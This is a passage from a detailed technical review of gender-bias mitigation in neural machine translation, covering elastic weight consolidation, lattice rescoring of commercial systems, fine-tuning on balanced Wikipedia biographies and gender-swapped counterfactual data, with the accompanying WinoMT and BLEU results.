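Moving a parameter by 0.2 adds 0.4λ to the loss if its F is 10, but only 0.004λ if its F is 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes parameters that the original task hardly depends on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important ones. They expected the penalty to work because a large network has many parameter settings that perform equally well, so a good solution for the new task is probably close to the old one.

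The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Training on the old data makes some parameter values more plausible than others, and the new data should update those plausibilities:

log p(θ | old and new data) = log p(new data | θ) + log p(θ | old data) + constant

The term log p(new data | θ) is the negative of the loss on the new data. Because log p(θ | old data) is too complicated to compute for a large network, Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve for each parameter. Each curve is centred on the parameter's old value, and a larger Fⱼ makes it narrower. Its logarithm is −½Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)² plus a constant. Reversing the signs gives the penalty, so that the most plausible parameters have the lowest loss. The formula for the gender experiment absorbs the ½ into λ.

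Weighting the parameters by importance helps a translation model keep its quality on the text it was originally trained for. Saunders, Stahlberg and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, fine-tuned an English-German news model on TED talks and then on 11,000 sentences about information technology. Its BLEU score on news fell from 37.8 to 8.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, to 32.3 with a penalty that treated all parameters alike, and to 35.8 with EWC. All three versions did about equally well on the information technology text.

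When models were fine-tuned on the handcrafted set, EWC limited the loss to 0.5 or 0.6 BLEU points in each language. Accuracy was less than a point lower than with early stopping in Spanish and Hebrew, and 4.1 points lower in German. Saunders and Byrne tuned the EWC penalty to balance BLEU against accuracy on WinoMT itself, which may have slightly inflated the EWC accuracies.

EWC's penalty can also protect the masculine default along with the model's knowledge of German. F comes from the biased data, so a parameter that makes the model more likely to output *Arzt* for doctors can count as important. Calculating F also requires the model's parameters and a sample of its training data, so someone who has access only to a commercial translation service can't use EWC.

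### Lattice rescoring on "der Arzt"

Lattice rescoring requires neither. It keeps the original model's translation and lets the fine-tuned model decide only the gender of the words in it. If the original model has translated "the doctor" as *der Arzt* and the doctor is a woman, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The original model translates the English sentence as usual. The result is fluent but contains *der Arzt*.
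2. A program looks up each word of the translation in a prepared list of gender variants. It keeps *der* and adds *die*, and it keeps *Arzt* and adds *Ärztin*. Words without variants stay as they are.
3. The program combines the options into a lattice, a graph in which every path from start to end is one version of the translation. With two options for each of the two words, there are four paths: *der Arzt*, *die Ärztin* and the mismatched *der Ärztin* and *die Arzt*.
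4. The fine-tuned model reads the English sentence and searches the lattice for the version it considers most probable. If it has learned to use the pronoun, it should choose *die Ärztin*.

In symbols, the original model B first produces a translation y_B of the source sentence x. If P(y_B) is the set of all gender variants of y_B, the final translation is

y = argmax p_DB(y | x), for y in P(y_B)

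where p_DB is the probability under the fine-tuned ("debiased") model and argmax selects the version with the highest probability.

*Syntactically Guided Neural Machine Translation* (2016) had already limited a neural system's output in this way, using a lattice of translations from an older type of system. Saunders and Byrne's new step was to fill the lattice with gender variants and have a model fine-tuned against bias choose among them. For the variants, they collected German words from the training data and took Spanish and Hebrew words from lists based on film and television subtitles. They then generated the other gender forms with software for German and Spanish and with a small set of gendered endings for Hebrew. Some of these forms are probably not real words, but Saunders and Byrne expected the fine-tuned model to give those a low probability.

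Rescoring with the converged models lowered BLEU by at most 0.2 points. It kept more than four fifths of those models' gain in accuracy in German and Spanish, but under three fifths in Hebrew. Rescoring with the early-stopped models gave lower accuracy in every language, at 74.5% in German, 64.2% in Spanish and 58.4% in Hebrew. The converged models, which were worse at general translation, were thus better at translating gender, and their other weaknesses did little harm because they could change only gender during rescoring.

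The Hebrew result was weak because rescoring can correct a noun's gender only if the original model has produced some form of the right noun, and the Hebrew model, with its small training set, often failed to do so. For example, rescoring can't help if the model omits "baker" or translates it as "bakery".

The stable BLEU scores are unsurprising, because rescoring can only replace a word with another gender form of it, and most words in a news report have none. Gender errors also have little effect on BLEU, so the scores can't show whether rescoring gave people in the news reports the wrong gender.

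### Correcting commercial systems from outside

Because rescoring needs only the text of a translation, Saunders and Byrne could try it on systems whose parameters and training data they had never seen. They took the WinoMT translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four commercial systems for their 2019 study and let the converged models choose among the gender variants. The accuracies before and after were:

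| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1 → 82.0 | 47.3 → 65.8 | 48.1 → 63.9 |
| Google Translate | 59.4 → 80.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 53.7 → 64.6 |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4 → 81.8 | 59.4 → 71.1 | 50.5 → 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 → 78.4 | 45.6 → 66.0 | 46.6 → 62.5 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The gap between the systems also narrowed in German, where accuracy had ranged from 48.6% to 74.1% and now ranged from 78.4% to 82.0%. In effect, Saunders and Byrne's rescoring model now determined the genders for all four systems, and they concluded that this model and the list of variants limited the result more than the original system's bias did.

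That also reduced the systems' reliance on stereotypes. Microsoft's German output started with the highest accuracy and gained the least, but its ΔS fell from 30.2 to 4.0. In Hebrew, ΔS fell for every system but stayed above 20 for three of them. Saunders and Byrne report only WinoMT scores for this experiment, so the effect on commercial systems' translations of ordinary text is unknown. The method also requires users to have their own translation model for the same language pair.

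A year later, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, repeated the combination of fine-tuning and rescoring on their own models and got lower scores. Accuracy was 79.4% in German, down from 81.7%, 62.2% in Spanish, down from 68.4%, and 53.1% in Hebrew, down from 63.8%. They suggest that different training settings or updates to WinoMT may be responsible. The baselines were also slightly lower in Spanish and Hebrew, but this explains only part of the difference, since the gain over the baseline in Hebrew also shrank, from 12.5 points to 5.6.

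Saunders and colleagues then tried rescoring without a fine-tuned model. The original translation model produced up to 20 gender variants of its translation. RoBERTa, a separate language model trained to resolve English pronouns, identified the person the pronoun referred to. A program then kept the variants in which the noun for that person had the pronoun's gender and chose the one to which the translation model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was higher than with fine-tuning in all three languages, at 81.8% in German, 63.5% in Spanish and 62.8% in Hebrew, and BLEU barely changed.

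This result required the long list of candidates. With only four, the method reached 76.4% in German and 53.9% in Spanish, well below fine-tuning. The original models could evidently produce many of the correct forms but ranked them too low. RoBERTa clearly resolves the coreference in this method, whereas it is harder to tell whether a fine-tuned translation model resolves it at all.

### A control without the professions in WinoMT

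One possible explanation for the higher scores is that the models had merely learned words for the professions in the test. To check this, Saunders and Byrne removed every profession that occurs in WinoMT, which left 216 of the 388 sentences. They brought the set back up to 388 with sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work", again balanced between men and women. The accuracies were:

| Model | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
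|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the WinoMT professions | 71.2 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the full set, early stopping | 78.3 | 68.6 | 65.7 |

Accuracy still rose by 11.1 points in German and 14.5 in Spanish, so most of the gain in these languages does not depend on seeing the tested professions. In Hebrew, however, almost two thirds of the gain disappeared. The Hebrew model, trained on 185,000 sentence pairs, had probably seen many of the professions rarely or never, so learning the words may have mattered more.

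Vocabulary does not account for all of the missing gain, though. The 172 replacement sentences contain "man" or "woman", which a model can translate correctly without using "his" or "her", so the reduced set provides less training in transferring gender from a pronoun to a noun. But the control may also hide some of the effect of vocabulary, because it removes overlap only in English. Two English job titles can share a translation, so the models may still have been trained on some of the German, Spanish or Hebrew nouns they needed for the test.

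Later in 2020, Saunders and colleagues exceeded the 71.2% for German by fine-tuning on the reduced set with a different training schedule and using the resulting model to rescore the baseline's translations. They reached 82.3% in German and 66.3% in Spanish, close to the 81.7% and 68.4% that rescoring had achieved with the full set. With suitable training, the models apparently didn't need examples of the tested professions in either language.

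The control can't show that the models learned coreference, because every sentence mentions only one person, even when a profession is replaced with another or with a description such as "tall woman". A model that gives everyone in a sentence the pronoun's gender fits all 388 sentences as well as one that identifies who the pronoun refers to.

Saunders and Byrne acknowledge that the set contains no examples of coreference resolution and suggest that more complex sentences might raise WinoMT scores further. They used simple sentences partly because they are easy to translate into new languages. In a later paper with Sallis, they found that the fine-tuned models often gave the pronoun's gender to the other person in the sentence too.

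### Stereotypes in Spanish and Hebrew

Saunders and Byrne describe the improvement from the handcrafted set as consistent across all WinoMT metrics and all language pairs. That is true of accuracy and of ΔG, which with early stopping moved from 18.6 to −0.7 in German, from 36.7 to 5.2 in Spanish and from 15.1 to −3.3 in Hebrew. It is not true of ΔS, the stereotype gap:

| Model | German ΔS | Spanish ΔS | Hebrew ΔS |
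|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.4 | 2.0 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuned without the WinoMT professions | 10.6 | −10.3 | 28.9 |
| Fine-tuned, early stopping | 6.5 | −8.7 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned to convergence | 6.3 | −3.9 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 8.4 | −8.2 | 25.3 |
| Baseline output rescored by the converged model | 1.5 | −8.0 | 12.9 |

The German results support the claim, but in Spanish, ΔS moved from 2.0 to −8.7 with early stopping, further from the ideal value of zero. A ΔS of −8.7 means the model did 8.7 points better on people who contradict the stereotype, such as female developers and male nurses, than on people who fit it. Saunders and Byrne say large negative values are as undesirable as large positive ones, but they don't explain the Spanish result.

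The Spanish baseline had a ΔS close to zero only because it translated nearly everyone as a man, so the move to −8.7 doesn't prove that fine-tuning made the model less fair. Accuracy rose by 19 points at the same time. But the Spanish figures aren't evidence that fine-tuning reduces stereotyping either, because the baseline used too few feminine forms for ΔS to measure its stereotyping.

At convergence, the Hebrew model's accuracy had risen by 21.3 points, but it still did 21.0 points better when a person's gender fitted the stereotype (ΔS). Its ΔG was only −4.2 because its errors on women and on men largely cancelled out, as Microsoft's did in German. EWC left ΔS almost unchanged, and fine-tuning on the set without the WinoMT professions raised it slightly. Only rescoring reduced it substantially, to 12.9.

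In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) used the same 388 sentences to fine-tune stronger baselines, which were Microsoft models trained on 35 to 135 million sentence pairs. They used the existing Spanish translations and added French and Italian ones.

| From English into | Accuracy, all sentences | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
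|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.8 → 76.8 | 69.9 → 89.6 | 52.0 → 77.6 |
| French | 53.5 → 78.2 | 71.9 → 92.2 | 41.4 → 76.1 |
| Italian | 41.2 → 56.8 | 51.8 → 67.2 | 34.9 → 53.2 |

In every language, accuracy rose more on the anti-stereotypical sentences than on the pro-stereotypical ones. The gap between the two roughly halved in French but shrank only from 17.9 to 12.0 in Spanish and from 16.9 to 14.0 in Italian. Since the Spanish gap stayed positive here, the negative values from 2020 were probably due more to the model trained on United Nations documents than to the handcrafted sentences. BLEU fell by 0.2 to 1.2 points, depending on the test set, and Naik and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in random training sentences.

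The translation company RWS, where Saunders later worked, tried the method on its own German and Spanish systems. According to *Reducing gender bias in Neural MT with fine-tuning*, the handcrafted set was 0.0005% of the size of the usual training data, and fine-tuning on it more than halved the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. BLEU on the company's internal tests did not change. Before fine-tuning, the F1 score for women in anti-stereotypical jobs was below the score for men by 13 points in German and 34 in Spanish. Afterwards, the scores were almost equal.

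But balanced sentences about professions don't always weaken stereotypes. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, used the template "He/She is the [profession]" with professions from WinoMT itself. They fine-tuned only the embedding layer of OPUS-MT, which turns each token into a vector. The gap between masculine and feminine forms shrank and BLEU stayed about the same, but ΔS rose in German and Spanish and fell only slightly in Hebrew. The stereotypes may have persisted because the rest of the network was fixed, so the model could make feminine nouns more likely but had little ability to change how it connected them to pronouns.

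## Fine-tuning on gender-balanced Wikipedia biographies

The handcrafted set consists of short, nearly identical sentences. Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, instead fine-tuned an English-Spanish model on 54,000 sentences from Wikipedia biographies, half from articles about women and half from articles about men. Accuracy on WinoMT rose from 46.6% to at most 49.8%. The best model improved greatly on people whose jobs fit the gender stereotype but did not improve on people whose jobs contradict it. One likely reason is that the women and men in the biographies have different jobs.

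### How GeBioToolkit collects the sentences

The biographies come from a program that Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet (2019) introduced in *GeBioToolkit*. Wikipedia's English and Spanish articles about a person are often not translations of each other, so the program has to find the sentences that happen to match:

1. It starts from a list of English articles about living people and follows Wikipedia's language links to the Spanish article on each person.
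2. A neural network called LASER turns every sentence into a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, whatever their language.
3. The program scores pairs of English and Spanish sentences and keeps the pairs that match best.
4. It counts the gendered pronouns in the whole article. If "she" is more common than "he", it labels the person, and every sentence from the article, as female.
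5. It drops pairs in which one sentence is at least 20% longer than the other, because the longer one often contains extra information. One Spanish sentence about the footballer Mahrez, for example, mentioned a daughter whom the English sentence left out.

The score in step 3 for an English sentence x and a Spanish sentence y is

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / ½(mₓ + m_y)

where cos measures how similar two vectors are, mₓ is the average similarity between x and its nearest neighbours among the Spanish sentences, and m_y is the same for y among the English ones. A general sentence such as "He won the award twice" may be close to dozens of Spanish sentences. Dividing by the averages favours pairs that are clearly closer to each other than to the alternatives.

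To check the matches, Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet showed seven speakers 50 sentences in English, Spanish and Catalan. On average, the speakers judged that 87.5% had the same meaning in all three languages, and a majority accepted 96%.

For the fine-tuning experiment, the program extracted about 27,000 sentences from women's biographies and 47,000 from men's. Costa-jussà and de Jorge deleted sentences from the men's set until the two sets were equal in size, which left 54,000 in total.

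Many of these sentences probably teach a model little about gender. One of GeBioToolkit's sample pairs matches "His poetry is characterized by a colloquial language" with *Su poesía se caracteriza por un lenguaje coloquial*, in which no Spanish word shows the poet's gender. Another matches "She was also recognised in 2015 by the British Council" with *También fue reconocida en 2015 por el British Council*, and here the model has to use "she" to choose *reconocida* over the masculine *reconocido*. But this pair trains the model on a participle, whereas WinoMT scores occupation nouns. Every sentence in the handcrafted English-Spanish set pairs such a noun with "his" or "her".

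### Mixing in the original data

Costa-jussà and de Jorge first trained a model on 2 million sentence pairs from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. They then fine-tuned it on new data mixed with some of the old, a method called mixed fine-tuning, to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

Mixed fine-tuning comes from Chu, Dabre and Kurohashi (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Simple Domain Adaptation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*. They adapted a Chinese-English model from patents to TED talks. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's average BLEU score on the talks from 2.6 to 16.4 but lowered its score on patents from 37.1 to 17.4. With mixed fine-tuning, the model scored 18.0 on the talks and 37.0 on patents, but training took longer because there was more data to process.

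Chu and colleagues repeated the smaller corpus in the mixture so that the larger one would not swamp it. Costa-jussà and de Jorge describe no such repetition. They tried the biographies alone, the biographies with 5% to 40% of Europarl, and the biographies with all of it. The biographies made up about 35% of the mixture with the least Europarl text and under 3% of the one with the most. As a control, Costa-jussà and de Jorge also trained a model from scratch on both corpora together. The results from English into Spanish were:

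| Training data | BLEU | Accuracy, all sentences | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl only | 26.9 | 46.6 | 53.5 | 44.3 | 28.5 |
| Both corpora, from scratch | 28.4 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 39.0 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies alone | 27.5 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned with 5% of Europarl | 28.5 | 47.5 | 57.3 | 43.1 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuned with 10% | 28.5 | 47.9 | 57.8 | 43.4 | 27.8 |
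| Fine-tuned with 20% | 28.7 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 44.1 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuned with 30% | 28.8 | 48.8 | 58.9 | 44.3 | 25.6 |
| Fine-tuned with 40% | 28.6 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 45.0 | 25.6 |
| Fine-tuned with all of Europarl | 28.7 | 49.8 | 66.3 | 44.5 | 18.2 |

Unlike the handcrafted set, the biographies raised BLEU. Costa-jussà and de Jorge report a gain of up to 2 points over the control. That gain was for a model translating from Spanish into English, whose score rose from 26.9 to 29.1. From English into Spanish, the direction that WinoMT tests, the best gain over the control was only 0.4 points.

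The models may have forgotten some of what they learned before fine-tuning, even though their BLEU scores rose. Costa-jussà and de Jorge measured BLEU on news articles, while the original model had learned from parliamentary debates. Biographies probably share more vocabulary with news than debates do, so adding them could improve the score even if the model got worse at translating debates. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, tested their models on the kind of text used in the original training.

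### Where the accuracy gain came from

The overall gain is small. The best model's accuracy of 49.8% is 2.5 points above the control and 2.8 points above the 47.0% that a system would get by translating everyone as masculine. With early stopping, the handcrafted set raised accuracy in Spanish by 19 points, although that experiment started from a different original model.

The gain was also uneven. Compared with the model trained only on Europarl, the best model gained 12.8 points on the pro-stereotypical sentences and 0.2 on the anti-stereotypical ones, so the gap between the two sets, ΔS, grew from 9.2 to 21.8. The highest accuracy any version reached on the anti-stereotypical sentences was 45.0%, against 44.3% before fine-tuning.

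A rising ΔS can simply mean that a model has given up a masculine default, so it helps to look at the women separately. If each set contains as many women as men, the accuracies and F1 scores together limit how many women each model can have got right:

| Women translated as women | Europarl only | Fine-tuned with all of Europarl |
|---|---|---|
| In pro-stereotypical sentences | 22–26% | 45–55% |
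| In anti-stereotypical sentences | 16–22% | 15–20% |

After fine-tuning, the model was about twice as likely to use feminine forms for women in jobs such as nursing, but probably no more likely to do so for women in jobs such as software development. Both groups should have benefited if the model had learned to infer gender from the pronoun.

In their conclusion, Costa-jussà and de Jorge write that the balanced data can reduce gender bias by "up to a 12.5% accuracy". The closest match in their results is the 12.8-point gain on the pro-stereotypical sentences. The gain on the whole test was about 3 points, and someone who reads only the conclusion could easily mistake the 12.5% figure for it. In discussing the separate results, Costa-jussà and de Jorge do acknowledge that high accuracy on one set and low accuracy on the other shows the models are still biased.

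The gains on the two sets should have raised overall accuracy by about 5 points, but it rose by only 3.2. Accuracy on the remaining 720 sentences must therefore have fallen from about 37% to 25%. The model may have got worse at translating them, or the scoring program, which learns its word matches from the translations it receives, may have matched some words differently when it scored the two sets on their own.

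It is also unclear how much of the gain came from balancing the data. The best model and the control learned from the same two corpora, so the 2.5-point difference between them must come from how Costa-jussà and de Jorge trained them. They fine-tuned the best model from a finished Europarl model, using a higher rate of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising examples. When they instead added the biographies to the training data from the start, overall accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, and accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 44.3% to 39.0%.

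Among the mixtures, accuracy rose steadily as the share of biographies fell, whereas one would expect the opposite if the biographies were responsible for the gain. Two further runs could have separated the causes, one continuing to train on Europarl alone with the higher dropout and the other fine-tuning on unbalanced biographies.

A stronger model can have an even larger gap. In 2024, Sant and colleagues measured 67.2% accuracy for NLLB-200 in Spanish, far higher than that of any model in this experiment, but its ΔS was 33.9.

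### Equal numbers of women and men in different jobs

Deleting men's sentences makes the totals equal, but it doesn't make women and men equally common in each occupation. Costa-jussà and de Jorge kept about 27,000 of the 47,000 sentences about men, or 57%. If they chose which to delete without regard to occupation, the ratio in every occupation changed by the same factor:

men per woman afterwards = 0.57 × men per woman before

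An occupation with 20 sentences about men for each one about a woman would still have a ratio of more than 11 to one. An occupation with five sentences about women for each one about a man would become more skewed, at almost nine to one. Only occupations that started with about 1.7 sentences about men for each one about a woman would end up balanced.

A model fine-tuned on gender-balanced biographies can still lower its loss by guessing gender from occupation, and the balance may even encourage this. When men dominate nearly every occupation in the training data, always choosing the masculine form works fairly well. When feminine forms are more common overall, the model gains more from learning which occupations they usually go with. That would explain why accuracy rose only on pro-stereotypical sentences, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

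Women and men are very unevenly represented across occupations in Wikipedia's biographies. In *Wikigender*, Bolón Brun, Gullón Altés and colleagues (2022) examined 1.38 million biographies from the English edition, 16.6% of them about women. They grouped the 100 most common occupations into ten fields, and men outnumbered women in all of them except modelling, which had five women for each man. Fields can remain unbalanced even when a dataset has equal numbers of sentences from women's and men's biographies. Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet had people correct 2,000 of GeBioToolkit's sentences, 1,000 from each group, and label the field of the person described. The most unbalanced categories were sports, religion, and one that combined law enforcement, social movements and the armed forces.

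Costa-jussà and de Jorge looked for stereotypes in their 54,000 sentences by training word embeddings on them. These are vectors that reflect which words occur in similar contexts. From pairs such as "he" and "she", they calculated a direction g that represents gender, and then measured how closely the vectors w of N occupations aligned with it:

direct bias = (|cos(w₁, g)| + … + |cos(w_N, g)|) / N

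The measured association with gender was 0.10 for the biographies and 0.23 for Europarl, where zero would mean none. In a second test, a program sorted stereotyped words, such as "diet" for women and "hero" for men, into two groups without being given their labels. The groups matched the stereotypes for 68% of the words in the biographies and 78% in Europarl, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Costa-jussà and de Jorge caution that the corpora are too different in size to compare directly. Even without that comparison, the 68% suggests that the balanced biographies still contained many of the associations that fine-tuning was supposed to weaken.

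Balancing each occupation separately would address the problem but discard much of the data. When Bolón Brun and colleagues did this for a study of how Wikipedia describes women and men, they kept 187,698 of their 1.38 million biographies. Some differences still remained. Their program could predict a person's gender 62.9% of the time from the nouns and adjectives in the article's introduction, with gendered words neutralised. It associated words about marriage with women and words about war with men.

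Two years after the fine-tuning experiment, Costa-jussà and another group, including Basta, described in *OCCGEN* (2022) a tool for balancing gender within occupations. The tool takes each person's gender and occupations from the database Wikidata. Within each occupation, it keeps equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of sentences about them. If an occupation has four women with five sentences between them and seven men with ten, the tool keeps at most four people of each gender and five sentences about each gender. It drops occupations in which only one gender appears. The group suggested using such data to reduce occupational stereotypes, but their experiments used it to test translation models rather than to fine-tune them.

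The weak result of 2020 therefore doesn't rule out fine-tuning on natural sentences. In *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023) got a much larger gain in German with balanced sentences from another corpus. Costa-jussà and de Jorge recognised that equal totals for women and men were only a first step. They proposed reversing the gender of the people in existing sentences so that women and men would appear in the same jobs.

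## Fine-tuning on gender-swapped copies of training sentences

A gender-swapped copy of a sentence changes a man to a woman, or a woman to a man, and leaves the rest unchanged. Fine-tuning on the originals and their copies gives a model examples of women and men in the same jobs and situations, which the Wikipedia biographies did not provide. The results depend heavily on how researchers make the copies. In 2020, a rough method raised the accuracy of an English-German model only from 60.1% to 63.0%, and it lowered accuracy in Hebrew. In 2023, a more careful method raised accuracy in Spanish from 55.8% to 77.2%, slightly more than the handcrafted sentences did, but it also caused a French model to translate "she" as "he".

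### Why swapping is harder in French than in English

Swapping words from a fixed list is enough to change the gender in most English sentences, though a few words need more care. "Her" becomes "his" in "her car" but "him" in "I saw her", so Naik and colleagues used a program that identifies parts of speech to choose between them.

In French, several words have to change together. *Le soldat allemand est très content* ("The German soldier is very happy") becomes *La soldate allemande est très contente*, with changes to the article, the noun and both adjectives. (Some French speakers call a woman *soldat* too, but Naik and colleagues use the feminine *soldate*.) A program that replaced only the noun would produce the ungrammatical *Le soldate allemand est très content*. The words that must agree also differ between languages. For example, verbs change with the gender of their subject in Hebrew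 but not in Spanish.

The English sentence then has to match the French. If the English is "The German soldier said he was very happy", the program must change "he" to "she" as well as changing *il* to *elle* and the four other French words. If the sentence mentions two people, the program must change the gender of the same person in both languages. Otherwise, the model is fine-tuned on a wrong translation.

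### Swapping the English and letting the model translate

Saunders and Byrne avoided editing the other language altogether. In the same 2020 paper that introduced the handcrafted set, they selected the training sentences with a gendered English word, about 2.1 million for German, 1.1 million for Spanish and 21,400 for Hebrew. They swapped the gendered words in the English and had the baseline model translate the result, a technique called forward translation. To separate the effect of swapping from the effect of using machine translations as references, they also fine-tuned on three related sets. The accuracies on WinoMT were:

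| Fine-tuning data | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| Gendered training sentences, unchanged | 60.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| The same English sentences, translated by the model | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.7 |
| Swapped English sentences, translated by the model | 63.0 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
| Unchanged and swapped sentences together | 64.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 |

Fine-tuning on the swapped sentences gave accuracy only 0.7 points higher than fine-tuning on the unchanged ones in Spanish, and 5.5 points lower in Hebrew. The third row shows that most of the Hebrew loss came from replacing the human translations with the model's own, which lowered accuracy by 4.9 points even without swapping. Swapping made little further difference. When the model translated both versions, swapping raised accuracy by 3.0 points in German and 2.1 in Spanish, but part of that gain only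 made up for the poorer reference translations.

The model translates the gender-swapped sentences itself, so the new training data contains the same errors it is meant to correct. For example, when the program changes "The engineer said he was tired" to "The engineer said she was tired", the model may still translate the engineer as *der Ingenieur*. The new pair then trains the model to use a masculine noun for a woman. This must have happened often, because the German baseline produced 3.4 masculine translations for each feminine one on WinoMT, which means it translated fewer than half of the women as women. In a 5% sample of very similar German training data, Tomalin and colleagues found "engineer" translated as *Ingenieur* 451 times and as *Ingenieurin* six times.

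The ratio of men to women in the model's output supports the same conclusion. After swapping, the English data for German had 2.4 female sentences for every male one, yet the model fine-tuned on the swapped sentences still translated 3.1 people as men for every one it translated as a woman.

Fine-tuning on the unchanged sentences raised accuracy a little in every language, but it also raised the stereotype gap ΔS, from 13.4 to 15.6 in German, from 2.0 to 10.8 in Spanish and from 26.4 to 31.7 in Hebrew. Saunders and Byrne suggest that this fine-tuning reinforces examples the model has already seen, including the stereotypical ones.

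General translation quality hardly fell in any of these experiments. BLEU never dropped by more than 0.9 points, and for German it rose from 42.7 to 43.4 after fine-tuning on the swapped sentences. The fine-tuning data were similar to the original training data, so the model lost little of what it had learned.

### Finding the words that must change

A program that edits the existing human translation avoids the biased translator. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, had already published such a program for text in a single language. It works in four steps:

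1. It analyses the sentence. For each word, it records the dictionary form, the part of speech and grammatical features such as gender and number. It also builds a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it belongs to, for example an adjective to its noun.
2. It changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. It works out which other words must now change gender.
4. It generates the new form of each of those words from its dictionary form.

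The third step uses a Markov random field, a model that assigns a probability to every combination of features by scoring pairs of linked words. For a sentence with dependency tree T and parts of speech p, the probability of the features m = m₁ … mₙ is

P(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) × ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

where the product runs over every link in the tree, from word i to word j with the grammatical relation ℓ:

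- ψ measures how well the features of two linked words fit together, given their parts of speech and their relation. The program learns these scores from sentences that linguists have analysed by hand, 14,187 of them for Spanish and 5,241 for Hebrew.
- φᵢ equals α if word i keeps its original features and 1 if it changes. Since α is greater than 1, the program changes a word only when it has a reason to. Zmigrod and colleagues set log α to 1, which makes α about 2.7.

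Take *allemand* after the program has changed *soldat* to the feminine *soldate*. If ψ is 10 for an adjective that agrees with its noun and 1 for one that doesn't, then changing the adjective scores 1 × 10 = 10 and keeping it scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, so the program writes *allemande*. (The values of ψ are invented for the example.)

Zmigrod and colleagues tested this on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had swapped by hand. With the simpler of two ways to calculate ψ, 93% of the gender changes the program made in Spanish were correct, but it made only 74% of the changes it should have. In Hebrew, the figures were 87% and 62%. The paper's main accuracy figures for the final word forms, 90% and 87%, are higher than 74% and 62% mainly because most words in a sentence don't have to change.

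The program misses many changes because it doesn't account for coreference, where two words refer to the same person. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), both nouns describe the same person. But two nouns joined by "and" can usually have different genders, so ψ does little to make the program change *escritor* when it changes *ingeniero*. Zmigrod and colleagues left coreference out because links between coreferring words would create loops in the tree, and the program could then no longer calculate the best combination exactly.

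They designed the method for language models, which predict text in one language. After they added gender-swapped copies of Wikipedia sentences to the training data, their measure of stereotyping fell by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Saunders and Byrne considered the program impractical for large translation datasets because it has trouble with sentences in which more than one word for a person must change.

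### Several hundred careful swaps

Naik and colleagues made the program usable for translation by keeping the dataset small and the sentences simple. From the training data of their Microsoft models, they selected sentence pairs whose English side

- had no more than 20 words,
- contained exactly one gendered pronoun and one profession from the handcrafted set,
- contained no names,
- began with a capital letter and ended with a punctuation mark.

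They also dropped pairs in which one side was more than three times as long as the other, and they took at most ten examples of each profession. They swapped only the pronoun in English. In the other language, they swapped the profession noun and used the Markov random field to find the words that agreed with it.

In French and Italian, the program rarely marked articles for change, so Naik and colleagues themselves marked every article or other determiner attached to the noun. The component that generates new word forms often left the profession noun unchanged and made many errors on determiners, so they looked up both in a dictionary and used the component mainly for adjectives. They also wrote rules for contractions, such as changing Spanish *de el* to *del*. Finally, they removed every pair in which the swapped translation was identical to the original.

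Together with the originals, this left 413 sentence pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian. Naik and colleagues had also tried forward translation and translating swapped sentences back into English, but the results were worse. As above, the likely explanation they give is that the translating model has the bias it is supposed to remove.

They fine-tuned on the swapped set, the handcrafted set, and both together, with or without a random sample of ordinary training sentences (200 for Spanish, 500 each for French and Italian). Each cell shows BLEU, averaged over two to four test sets, followed by WinoMT accuracy.

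| Fine-tuning data | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 36.4 / 55.8 | 35.0 / 53.5 | 34.7 / 41.2 |
| Handcrafted | 35.9 / 76.8 | 34.0 / 78.2 | 34.0 / 56.8 |
| Handcrafted and random | 36.3 / 75.9 | 34.6 / 72.2 | 34.9 / 55.8 |
| Swapped | 36.3 / 77.2 | 34.9 / 70.6 | 34.6 / 57.3 |
| Swapped and random | 36.3 / 77.2 | 34.6 / 73.4 | 34.8 / 58.0 |
| All three | 36.4 / 78.8 | 34.7 / 75.1 | 34.5 / 60.2 |

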